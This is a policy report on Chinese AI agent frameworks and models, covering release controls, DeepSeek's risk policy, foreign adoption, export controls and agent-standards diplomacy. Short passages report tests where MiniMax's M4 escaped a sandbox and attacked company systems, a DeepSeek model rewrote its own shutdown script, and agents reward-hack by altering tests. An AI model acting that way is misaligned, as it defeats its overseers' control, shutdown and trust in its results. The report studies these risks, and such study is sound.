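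The delay gave defenders a short head start but no lasting control over the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities. Once Z.ai publishes the weights, it can't make everyone who downloads them register.

Official pressure may have contributed to the two-week delay. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, including by preventing public release altogether. However, Z.ai's own security explanation fits the delay better, since foreigners can still download the model once the two weeks are over.

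Moonshot made a more lasting change to Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards, but kept general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

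Moonshot limited the growth of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but the model still did better than its predecessor. Because the change is in the weights, it also applies when people run the model on their own servers, whereas a filter on Moonshot's website would not. These users can try to restore the skill through further training.

China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the announcement. The draft is unlikely to have caused Moonshot's choice of training data, because the company must have chosen the data before training the model. But Moonshot could have known about the plans earlier, or used them to decide how to present the model.

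Security concerns abroad may also explain what companies release. A US–UK government analysis found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A company with foreign customers has reason to avoid being known for the most dangerous downloadable model, whatever its own government requires.

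MiniMax went further with its M4 model, withholding some capabilities from the public release and offering them only to approved research institutions in China. In tests, M4 could combine flaws to escape a sandbox and attack MiniMax's own systems, so the company strengthened those systems. This account comes from *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper that presents such steps as responsible conduct by Chinese companies.

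MiniMax's choice resembles the tiered approach to open weights that Cheung and Wang saw emerging in August, under which the most sensitive models would stay in China. That makes official influence plausible, but MiniMax also had its own reason to hold something back, because its model had just attacked the company's infrastructure.

### DeepSeek's policy and ByteDance's new department

DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December has a clearer connection to a Chinese rule. It makes an AI science and technology ethics committee responsible for supervising the company's risk management. The ethics review rules of 2 April require companies to set up such committees, whereas the draft rules required this only "where conditions permit".

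The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, law, policy, product and other teams, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*. Its work covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and assigns it to a level:

- **L1:** The model is less capable than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can release it after the usual safety tests.
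- **L2:** It matches or exceeds the best open-weight model but not the leading models available only through controlled services. It needs further risk analysis, safeguards and the committee's approval before DeepSeek publishes the weights.
- **L3:** It matches or exceeds those leading models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

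The ethics rules probably explain the committee better than they explain these levels. DeepSeek's policy also refers to red lines from a voluntary framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. That result may have affected the timing, but a week seems too short to design the whole system and set up a committee.

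Those percentages also show why the policy treats hosted services and downloadable weights separately. DeepSeek has to test a model without its server filters before publishing the weights, so a model may pass the review for the hosted service but fail the review for open release.

This could be a significant change for self-hosted agents, but the policy is too new to have a track record. DeepSeek chooses the comparison models, judges the remaining risk and appoints the committee. 刘 notes that it's unclear how strictly companies will follow such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

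DeepSeek has also worked on agentic reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent might alter a test so that its broken program passes. AI Safety in China covered the work in October 2026, but no known official action prompted it. Developers have a strong commercial reason to fix this problem because customers want working programs. If the fix is part of the model's training, people who download the weights will benefit too.

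ByteDance's new AI data and safety department is even harder to interpret. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) puts it at the top level of the company, alongside the Seed model group and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

The department grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. It reportedly finds, generates, cleans and checks training data. This work can improve safety, but it is also an ordinary part of building a model. ByteDance may have created the department to prepare for stricter regulation, or simply to put its data staff in one place. No change to Coze Studio or DeerFlow is known to be connected to the department.

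### Did official guidance change open-source defaults?

Version histories are a more direct test because they show when a published program changed. The table compares some of the main safety changes with official acts.

| Change in published code | Date | Relevant official act | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coze Studio 0.5.0 makes its sandbox the default | By February 2026 | Vulnerability rules, 2021 | Possible, but the change came before the 2026 agent guidance |
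| AgentScope 2.0 adds its three-way permission system | May 2026 | Implementation Opinions, 8 May 2026 | Weak, because development must have started earlier |
| OpenSandbox adds signatures for its code-running image | June 2026 | Implementation Opinions | Fits the call for supply-chain security, but is also common practice |
| AgentScope 2.0.5 lets file reads pass without a prompt | By early August 2026 | Implementation Opinions | None, since the default became less strict |
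| Kimi Code 2.1.0 fixes gaps in file access and project trust | 23 September 2026 | Framework 3.0, 14 September 2026 | Weak, because these were repairs to specific flaws |

Coze Studio's sandbox is the most important improvement to a default setting, but the 2026 guidance can't be the reason for it. The older vulnerability rules may have contributed, as may the risk of an embarrassing attack.

QwenPaw's switch to accepting connections only from the user's own computer closely matches the industry ministry's advice to limit internet exposure. The ministry may have influenced the change, but this hasn't been shown, because the advice is standard for almost any server and the change came in an early release whose date is unconfirmed.

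Developers' experience with users seems to have affected what they release more visibly than the rules have. Ten days after Framework 3.0 was published, Moonshot withdrew some of Kimi Code's stricter checks, so it evidently didn't see the new guidance as a reason to keep them all.

If guidance had become an important influence on these frameworks, several projects would probably have adopted similar defaults soon after it appeared, much as the hosted apps removed their custom characters in July. The known version histories show no such pattern. Release notes rarely explain why a company made a change, so they can't rule out private conversations with officials, and some developers may have followed a draft before its publication.

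The difference probably depends largely on who faces consequences. A regulator can tell a company to switch off a hosted feature and then open the app to check, but it can't do this for copies of published code that people run themselves.

Even binding rules don't guarantee prompt fixes to the code companies release. Three flaws in Coze Studio, for example, remain unpatched, so operators of self-hosted copies have to restrict who can log in until ByteDance fixes them.

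## How widely are these frameworks used outside China, and what travels with the code?

Coze Studio's unpatched flaws are as dangerous on servers abroad as on servers in China. There seems to be no public count of users outside China for Coze Studio, AgentScope, DeerFlow or Kimi Code. Anyone can download the code without registering, so the makers may not know how many they have either.

### What the available figures measure

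| Measure | What it can show | Why it isn't a count of foreign users |
|---|---|---|
| Package downloads | Growth in use, and sometimes the country of each download | Automated systems download the same package repeatedly |
| Container pulls | Interest in running a server version | Totals build up over years, include updates and usually have no country |
| Forks (copies made on GitHub) | Possible plans to change the code | Many forks never change, and private copies don't appear |
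| GitHub stars | Attention from developers | A star is a bookmark |
| Contributors by country | Help with maintenance from abroad | Stating a location is optional, and most users never contribute |
| Named adopters | Real use by a particular organisation | Companies rarely name the software inside their products |

Package downloads probably come closest to measuring use, but they can mislead badly. Suppose a company in Munich has a test system that reinstalls AgentScope 50 times a day. The system adds 1,500 downloads in a month, even if only one developer there uses the framework.

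Country figures for Python packages overstate the share of downloads from outside China. Python's main package index records where downloads come from, but many developers in China use mirrors, which are copies of the index on Chinese servers, and the index doesn't record those downloads. The main registry for JavaScript and TypeScript (Kimi Code is written in TypeScript) publishes download totals but doesn't break them down by country.

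GitHub stars are the easiest figures to find but the least useful for measuring use outside China. Dify has about five times as many stars as Coze Studio, but this doesn't show that it has five times as many users or where those users live.

Contributor lists can understate a project's use outside China. If a company's own employees write nearly all the code, the project can have thousands of foreign users but hardly any foreign contributors.

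No large foreign company seems to have described its use of AgentScope, Coze Studio or DeerFlow in any detail, though such accounts would be the best evidence of adoption. One documented use of other Chinese agent software abroad is criminal. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for AI penetration testing (probing a system's defences by attacking it), running on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that such tools reach users abroad, but it doesn't show how many people there use them.

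### Chinese models in US companies

The use of Chinese models is much better documented than the use of these frameworks. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over about a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

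These figures don't show how widely the frameworks are used, because a developer can run Alibaba's Qwen in a US framework or a US model in AgentScope. OpenRouter also counts only the requests that pass through it, so its figures miss companies that run downloaded models on their own servers.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives examined three companies that use Chinese models. They began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor. Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that the committees asked why the companies had chosen Chinese models and what contact they had had with the models' makers. The committees added DoorDash in July, after co-founder Andy Fang posted about using Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to review code.

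The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their findings on 20 November. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the companies' own accounts:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
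- Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one, embedded in a larger system, would take up to six months.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreements with them, so sales figures would have missed this use. Sales figures also miss a company's use of a framework it downloads for free.

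All three cases are about models. Cursor is an agent platform, and its permission prompts and sandbox are presumably Anysphere's own work, so the Chinese model affects what the agent tries to do more than what the software lets it do. For someone using AgentScope with a US model, the Chinese component is the framework, which mainly affects what the agent is allowed to do.

### The proposed limits and the replies

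The chairs made 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The chairs also want the government to test Chinese models systematically and support US open-weight alternatives. Another recommendation, an "AI bill of materials", would show buyers which models a product contains.

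The chairs compare the models to network equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE, which small US carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it. The chairs argue that models are harder to trace than radio equipment because someone can download, adapt and rename one. Composer 2 supports that argument fairly well. DoorDash's estimates suggest that removing a model may often be much easier than removing the equipment was for the carriers.

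None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. DoorDash had responded to the inquiry in August, when a spokesperson said the company supported US leadership in AI and wanted the technology to benefit the real economy, not just the biggest companies, according to 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to ideological divisions and technology blockades. Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned it would raise costs for US companies and consumers.

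The chairs accept part of the companies' case. In their July letter to DoorDash, they recognised that Chinese models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more customisation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). The committees also said that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

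Two days before the chairs published their findings, Reuters reported that the White House was considering a milder measure, which would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Disclosure would discourage companies from using the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

Neither the proposed contract ban nor the disclosure rule clearly covers frameworks. A federal contractor could apparently comply while running a US model in AgentScope, but not while running Qwen in a US framework. Yet the tests of KimiClaw and OpenClaw suggest that the software around a model can change the outcome a great deal. A bill of materials for an agent would be more useful if it also listed the framework, its version and its main settings.

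### Installing AgentScope abroad

AgentScope is a good example of what a foreign user actually receives, because its documentation covers most of the settings that matter.

| Item | What comes with AgentScope 2.0 | What it means for a user abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A choice of local files, Docker or a cloud sandbox, with no confirmed single default | The developer has to choose the isolation |
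| Approval mode | Reads pass, and other calls need a rule or a prompt (version 2.0.5) | The same protection as in China |
| Model provider | The developer connects one | The provider receives the agent's working record |
| Server location | The framework runs wherever the developer installs it | The model or sandbox may be in another country |
| Telemetry (automatic usage reports to the maker) | Unconfirmed | The user needs to check the code or its network traffic |
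| Updates | Public releases | A fix protects only those who install it |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | The user may change and sell the software, but gets no warranty |

The choice of model largely decides whether data goes to a Chinese company. Suppose a firm in Lisbon uses AgentScope for the budget errand, with a Docker sandbox on its own server and a US company's model. The errand itself doesn't require a connection to China. If the firm switches to Alibaba's hosted Qwen service, the framework sends Lin's email to Alibaba three times, because the agent makes three model calls after reading the email and each call includes the record so far.

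The Alibaba regional address the developer entered determines which country that email goes to. A server in Singapore keeps the data physically outside China, but the server still belongs to a company that answers to Chinese authorities. The firm can avoid both problems by running downloaded Qwen weights on its own server, as Airbnb does.

Developers have a similar choice of sandboxes, since AgentScope works with Alibaba Cloud's and with one from E2B, a US competitor. Free code can lead developers to the maker's paid services. Tech Policy Press suggests this is one benefit of open models for China, because people who use Qwen may send more business to Chinese cloud companies. AgentScope's support for E2B makes it easier for developers to avoid relying on Alibaba Cloud for sandboxes.

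Telemetry is easy to investigate even when the documentation is unclear about it. A developer can search the code for outside addresses, or run the agent on a test machine and record every connection it attempts. The check is worth repeating after an upgrade.

Upgrades can also change the safeguards, as when AgentScope made its default for reading files more permissive. But a shared server that was never upgraded to 2.0.7 still has the workspace bug. Foreign users who can't follow developer discussions in Chinese may also miss the reason for a change or an early warning about a flaw.

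AgentScope's licence lets foreign users keep using a version they already have, even if Alibaba later publishes new versions on different terms. Some models come with stricter conditions. Moonshot, and later Alibaba with its largest Qwen 3.8 model, have sought a share of revenue from other companies that host their weights. An agent can therefore combine freely licensed code with a model that costs money to offer as a service.

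### What stays in China

A foreign user who downloads a framework doesn't get the filters on the maker's hosted service. Without them, there is less political censorship but also less protection against dangerous requests, though anything the developers trained into the model remains. Concordia AI's shutdown tests on a DeepSeek model show how much safety can depend on the provider's guardrails.

Filing duties don't transfer with the code. A Portuguese company that offers a Chinese-made agent only to people in Portugal has no obligations to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and has to follow local law instead. The company can't treat the maker's Chinese registration as evidence that its own installation is safe, because the registration covers a service with a particular model, filters and staff.

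When an organisation runs the code itself, the greatest loss may be the maker's monitoring. The operator of a hosted platform can notice that one account is sending thousands of suspicious requests, suspend it, keep the logs and fix a flaw for every customer at once. An organisation running its own copy has to do this work itself. Small organisations, which are the most likely to install free software, are also the least likely to have someone watching the logs at night.

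Some users will welcome the absence of monitoring because it means a Chinese company isn't reading their requests. They can replace much of what they lose with a local log, a rule that limits outgoing connections and a subscription to security notices.

### China's export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Their notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), puts 23 of them in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November.

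The strictest category of China's export controls seems to have little to do with general-purpose frameworks. It would ban exports of core technology for agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It also covers AI that generates and varies malicious code. Exporting AI that helps people find software flaws would require a licence.

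The draft treats the main ways of supplying AI abroad quite differently. The table follows the ministry's explanation in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How the technology reaches a foreign user | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open source or research papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release of listed AI technology | Automatic licence, with approval close to immediate |
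| Local deployment abroad of a restricted model | Counts as an export |
| The same, on the company's own cloud abroad | Counts as an export, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Access through a programming interface, app, website or online software | Not an export of the model technology |
| Small versions that run on a user's device | Not an export of the model technology |

AgentScope's published code is therefore outside the proposed controls, and a new release that fixes bugs or adds an approval step almost certainly is too. The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export. Alibaba would need to be more careful about releasing an agent designed to find software flaws, which might be on the restricted list. Under the draft, open-source publication of restricted technology would still get an automatic licence, though presumably publication of prohibited technology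 would not.

Companies already have to register before exporting any listed technology. This requirement began on 16 October and continues until the revised list takes effect. It covers licences that let people abroad use technology from China, which arguably include open-source licences. But the registration form is poorly suited to a public GitHub release, because it requires the recipient, destination country and expected value, and such a release has no particular recipient or price.

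The controls may slightly favour hosted services. A foreign bank might need an export licence to install a restricted model on its own servers, but could use the model through the Chinese company's interface without one. The bank's requests would then go to that company instead of staying in-house.

The exemption for open source fits a wider policy. Tech Policy Press argues that Beijing hasn't yet settled how to balance openness against control, and will probably restrict releases only when it sees risks that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits and can't be reduced in other ways. If officials tighten the rules later, foreign users will keep the code they have but may lose access to new versions and security fixes.

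### Restrict the code, or inspect it?

Part of the case for restricting Chinese frameworks is that a framework holds login keys and runs commands, so a malicious update could do immediate damage even if the model is trustworthy. China's vulnerability rules add a risk that users can't remove by reading the code, because the industry ministry may know about a flaw in AgentScope before users abroad do.

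There is no public evidence that any of these companies has put a backdoor in its framework. The flaws found so far look like ordinary mistakes, much like n8n's. The lack of evidence for backdoors means more with published code than with a closed product, because outsiders can inspect the code. A blogger who read Coze Studio's source code described its missing isolation in the same month that ByteDance published the code.

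Models are much harder to inspect than frameworks. A developer can find the line of code that opens a network connection, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Bot Mutiny mentions independent research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when requests mentioned politically sensitive subjects. An agent using such a model could produce unsafe programs even if its framework contained nothing suspicious. Lawmakers therefore have more reason to treat models as opaque than to treat frameworks that way.

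Still, published code protects people only if somebody reviews it and keeps reviewing it as it changes. Most companies can't examine every update to a program that changes as often as Kimi Code, along with all the outside packages it depends on. Coze Studio's sandbox also downloads a package while it runs, so someone who checks only the main code may miss part of what reaches the server.

Because foreign operators have the right to change the code, those with a capable programmer can fix Coze Studio's three open flaws without waiting for ByteDance. They can also remove a feature they distrust, block connections to unfamiliar addresses or move to another framework. Switching frameworks may take longer than replacing a model, since a company's tools, stored memory and permission rules are often specific to one framework.

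A general ban would be hard to justify on this evidence. It would take useful sandboxes and permission systems away from developers, and the tools they used instead would have the same kinds of flaws. It would also be hard to enforce, because anyone can copy and rename the code.

Limits make more sense for power grids, hospitals and government networks, where an attacker who knew of a flaw a few days early could do great harm. Even there, a ban on the original could still allow a version maintained by a trusted local company that reviews each change. That company would have to add Alibaba's or ByteDance's security fixes quickly, because once a fix is public, attackers can use it to find the flaw in unpatched copies.

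## Are they changing international norms for agent safety?

Chinese agent software could affect people who never install it by changing what they expect from other agents. A norm here means a safeguard that developers or governments come to expect, even if no law requires it. For example, a confirmation prompt before an agent deletes a file has become a norm if users complain when it is missing or government buyers reject products without it.

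Chinese companies and officials have submitted many proposals to international bodies, but none of those bodies seems to have adopted a Chinese text on agent identity, permissions or logging. The best-documented influence is that of US and European software on Chinese products.

### Four routes to a norm

| Route | How it could work | Convincing evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied defaults | Foreign developers imitate a setting from a Chinese framework | Code history or release notes that credit the Chinese project | A similar setting that appears later |
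| Shared protocols | Foreign agents follow Chinese connection rules so they can work with Chinese agents | Foreign products that support the protocol, especially outside China | A published specification |
| Standards bodies | A Chinese proposal becomes part of an international standard | Adopted text on identity, permissions or logging that comes from the proposal | Membership, attendance, submitted drafts |
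| Foreign governments' reactions | Officials recommend, copy or restrict Chinese software, and companies adjust | A rule or guideline that gives the software as a reason | Similar wording |

Similar safety practices are weak evidence that one framework influenced another, because engineers with the same problem often find the same solution. For example, developers who let a program delete files are likely to think of requiring user confirmation first.

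Foreign governments' distrust of Chinese software can also lead to new norms. If the US adopts the "AI bill of materials" that two House committee chairs proposed, companies everywhere may start listing the AI models their products use. Chinese models would have helped cause that change, although no Chinese developer asked for it.

### Foreign designs in Chinese products

Alibaba adapted Qwen Code from Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, and kept its basic approval modes, including the default and YOLO. It has since added its own modes, but the shared code and names show where the defaults came from, which is the kind of evidence the first route requires.

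MCP, which Anthropic created, has spread even further. AgentScope, Qwen Code, Kimi Code and Tencent's CodeBuddy all support it, and an Alibaba engineer told an international standards meeting in July 2026 that the company was deploying it. These companies have a strong commercial reason to support MCP, because a framework without it can't easily use the many tools that other people have built for the protocol.

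MCP also includes security rules. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that MCP incorporates OAuth 2.1, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. A Chinese developer who follows that part of the specification is adopting a foreign norm on permissions.

Weaker safety practices came to China through OpenClaw. Its permissive defaults caused problems for the Chinese companies that built products on its code and for the officials who issued warnings about it. Chinese developers have changed what they imported, and the comparison of KimiClaw and OpenClaw suggests that some of these changes made it less safe.

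No US or European project is known to credit AgentScope, Coze Studio or DeerFlow for a safety default. Developers read each other's code and rarely record where they got an idea, so some may have copied a default without crediting it. But US coding agents already commonly asked by default before making a change, so that practice is unlikely to have spread from Chinese projects.

### China's protocol and a community rival

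China's June 2026 standards on connecting agents introduced the Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had more than 70 companies and other organisations help write the standards. MIIT's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026) acknowledges MCP and A2A, a protocol Google started for communication between agents, but says there is no international consensus on them and they don't fully meet the industry's needs.

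AIP differs from them most in how it handles identity. A registration provider verifies an agent, creates an account for it, and issues an identity code and credentials, which the provider can later suspend or revoke. Agents must check each other's identity before they interact, and the result helps determine what each may access.

Foreign companies have little reason to adopt this yet, because the documents are technical guidance, which is weaker than an ordinary national standard. But China's standards agency plans to make the identity code mandatory after pilot tests, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*. SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, warns that every agent operating there may then need a Chinese-format identifier.

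A mandatory code would give China influence through access to its market. A European company that sells an agent in Shanghai would have to support the code there, and might use the same software at home to avoid maintaining two versions. But it could just as easily switch the code on only in China, which would comply with the local rule without creating an international norm.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source community project, takes a different approach. Its identity method, did:wba, relies on existing web infrastructure, according to bilingual slides from the AI Agent Protocol Community Group at W3C, the body that sets many of the web's technical standards. Each agent's identifier points to a document on a website that contains the key for checking the agent's signature. A company can therefore vouch for its agents through its own web address, without a national registrar.

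This method suits two companies in different countries, because neither has to trust the other country's registration system. It offers less assurance about who is behind an agent, since a fraudster can buy a web address too. The slides list authentication, authorisation, agent descriptions and discovery (how agents find each other) among the unfinished parts. Anyone can join a W3C community group, and what these groups publish isn't a W3C standard.

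### What have the standards bodies adopted?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, has received the most detailed Chinese proposals. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, but a draft gains standing only if a working group adopts it, and even then it may never become a standard. Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them.

For example, *Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system based on ANP. Its five authors came from the ANP community, Huawei and China's three big telecoms operators. It was meant to be informational, so it wouldn't have set a standard even if the IETF had published it. That version was due to expire in April 2026.

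Another group of drafts concerns agent gateways, which are servers that register agents and relay their communications with agents elsewhere. A gateway could improve safety by checking permissions and keeping records in one place. It would also give telecoms companies a new service to sell and give its operator considerable power to block or monitor agents.

*Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC)*, the first request for an IETF meeting on gateways, lists AIP and ANP among the projects implementing the work. A related draft submitted to the IETF in February 2026 includes an "Agent Identity Code" and a central service that issues credentials. Its terms are so close to those in China's standard that the resemblance is unlikely to be accidental. This is the clearest known attempt to bring the Chinese identity design to an international body.

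They are still only trying to change international norms. The IETF lists 18 related documents, and the visible entries, including those on architecture and protocols, are only submitted drafts. A later IETF request was for a discussion of whether gateways belong in the organisation's work at all, and explicitly not for a working group. The IETF agenda for July 2026 listed speakers from ZTE, China Telecom and Alibaba on the problem and possible uses.

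A separate proposal on communication between agents got further. On 23 July, engineers from Huawei, China Mobile and Alibaba presented it in Vienna with colleagues from Nokia and Cisco. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records these non-binding votes:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 |
| Should it form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 |
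| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 |

People liked the idea of a group much more than the plan for it. One of the proponents, Nokia's Laurent Ciavaglia, pointed out that a scope can be incomplete without being wrong, which may explain some of the "no" votes. Few people were willing to implement a protocol, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to create a norm, because a protocol has no effect on safety until somebody builds it into a product.

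Even if the group succeeds, it might have little to do with permissions. The proposal mainly concerns context, the shared record that lets agents continue a task across interruptions, devices and companies. Its proponents left identity and authorisation to other IETF groups, and the draft charter excluded agents' "behavioral security". Stephen Farrell, a participant, worried that passing authorisation information between agents was very complicated and that nobody had shown how to do it safely.

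Work on logging is at an equally early stage. An IETF meeting on auditing in November 2026 was due to discuss what a group should cover, but not to hear presentations of proposed solutions. Useful logging requires more than saving a list of tool calls. At the July meeting, Naveed Ihsanullah argued that an audit record is useful only if it identifies the person or organisation responsible for the agent, even after the agent's login has expired.

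Chinese companies have joined the Agentic AI Foundation at the Linux Foundation, which now hosts MCP and A2A. Huawei is a Gold Member and Lenovo also belongs, according to Geopolitechs. Membership gives them a way to propose changes, but no safety rule in either protocol is known to come from them. A merged change to MCP's authorisation rules would be much better evidence of influence than membership.

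The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has at least discussed Chinese practice. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a record of discussions rather than an adopted standard, mentions China's content rules and the security work of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, alongside US and international frameworks. It also warns that organisations may soon have too many agents to keep a comprehensive register of them in a single inventory. China's identity system could face the same problem on a national scale.

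China's influence at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is still only predicted. SESEC considers it highly likely that China will develop its protocols at home and then propose them to ISO, the ITU and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The prediction is reasonable because Chinese officials have said they want to take part in international standards, but any proposal would need other countries' support.

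### Diplomacy

China also promotes agent standards through diplomacy. On 17 July 2026, the CAC and other organisations proposed a non-binding global initiative on trust and connections between agents. It covers identification methods, shared interfaces, cybersecurity and rules for moving data across borders, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*.

The proposal includes technical, financial and training support for developing countries, which may be its most influential part. A government without its own specialists has good reason to accept a ready-made system that comes with funding and training. A foreign law or government contract requiring the Chinese identity design would be evidence of this influence, but none is known so far.

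The World AI Cooperation Organization launched on the same day in Shanghai, its permanent headquarters. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Li calls it the first intergovernmental organisation dedicated to AI and says its aims are global development and coordinated governance. Governments had signed the founding agreement a day earlier, according to CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026).

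Those aims are too broad to show what the organisation would ask of an agent, and it isn't known to have issued any rules on permissions or logging. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the accompanying conference, but attendance doesn't commit a government to anything.

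Talks between China and the United States could affect incident reporting. Axios reported that, after a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel might help if a hijacked agent in one country attacked a hospital in the other, since the two governments could establish what had happened before either treated the attack as deliberate.

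To do that, each side would need reliable records of which agent acted and on whose instructions, so the channel could eventually encourage common expectations about identity and logging. No shared format for such records is known. Because the talks are between governments, Chinese agent frameworks would have contributed little to any resulting norm.

### Singapore's framework, control by control

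Singapore is a useful comparison because it deals with both Chinese and US technology companies. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 of its framework for agents on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The framework is advice for organisations that deploy agents. The table compares it with China's Implementation Opinions and their supporting standards.

| Control | Chinese guidance | Singapore's framework | Main difference |
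|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Agents stay within the user's authorisation, and device agents get minimum access | Minimum access for a limited time or session, and normally no more than the authorising person has | Singapore gives more detail for workplaces |
| Human approval | Users have the final say, and developers sort decisions into three classes | A person approves high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Singapore also asks organisations to check the reviewers |
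| Logging | Agents' actions are traceable, possibly with blockchain for important uses | Organisations log several layers of activity, set alerts and prevent deletion of failure records | Singapore describes how to use the logs |
| Identity | A registration provider issues a unique code | Each agent has a verifiable identity linked to a person, department or supervising agent | China plans an outside register, while Singapore's advice is for each organisation to keep its own |

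The two governments agree on the basic controls: narrow access, a person in charge and a record of what happened. They differ more on who should run the controls, especially for identity. China's approach could let people outside a company check its agents, but it gives the registrar power over which agents can take part. A register inside one company is easier to set up but gives outsiders little information.

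IMDA would let an agent make a payment after a person approves it. This is closer to the Implementation Opinions than to the Chinese software association's stricter standard for device agents.

IMDA gives more specific advice on approval fatigue. It suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since very few rejections or very fast replies may mean reviewers aren't reading the requests. It also recommends refusing an action when no supervisor can be reached. AgentScope's recommended mode for scheduled jobs does this, but Kimi Code's Never Ask mode doesn't.

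One case in the framework shows that similar rules can easily arise independently. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, sorts its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake could be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles the 60% of requests with the lowest risk, such as password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

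These tiers closely match China's three classes of decisions, but nothing suggests that Dayos took them from Beijing. A company that asks what could go wrong and who could fix it will probably end up with similar tiers.

The timing also makes direct influence from the Implementation Opinions less likely. China issued them only 12 days before Singapore's version 1.5, which already included feedback from more than 60 companies on an earlier version. IMDA's pages on agents' limits and identities cite consultancies, the OpenID Foundation and Microsoft, among others, but none of China's policy documents.

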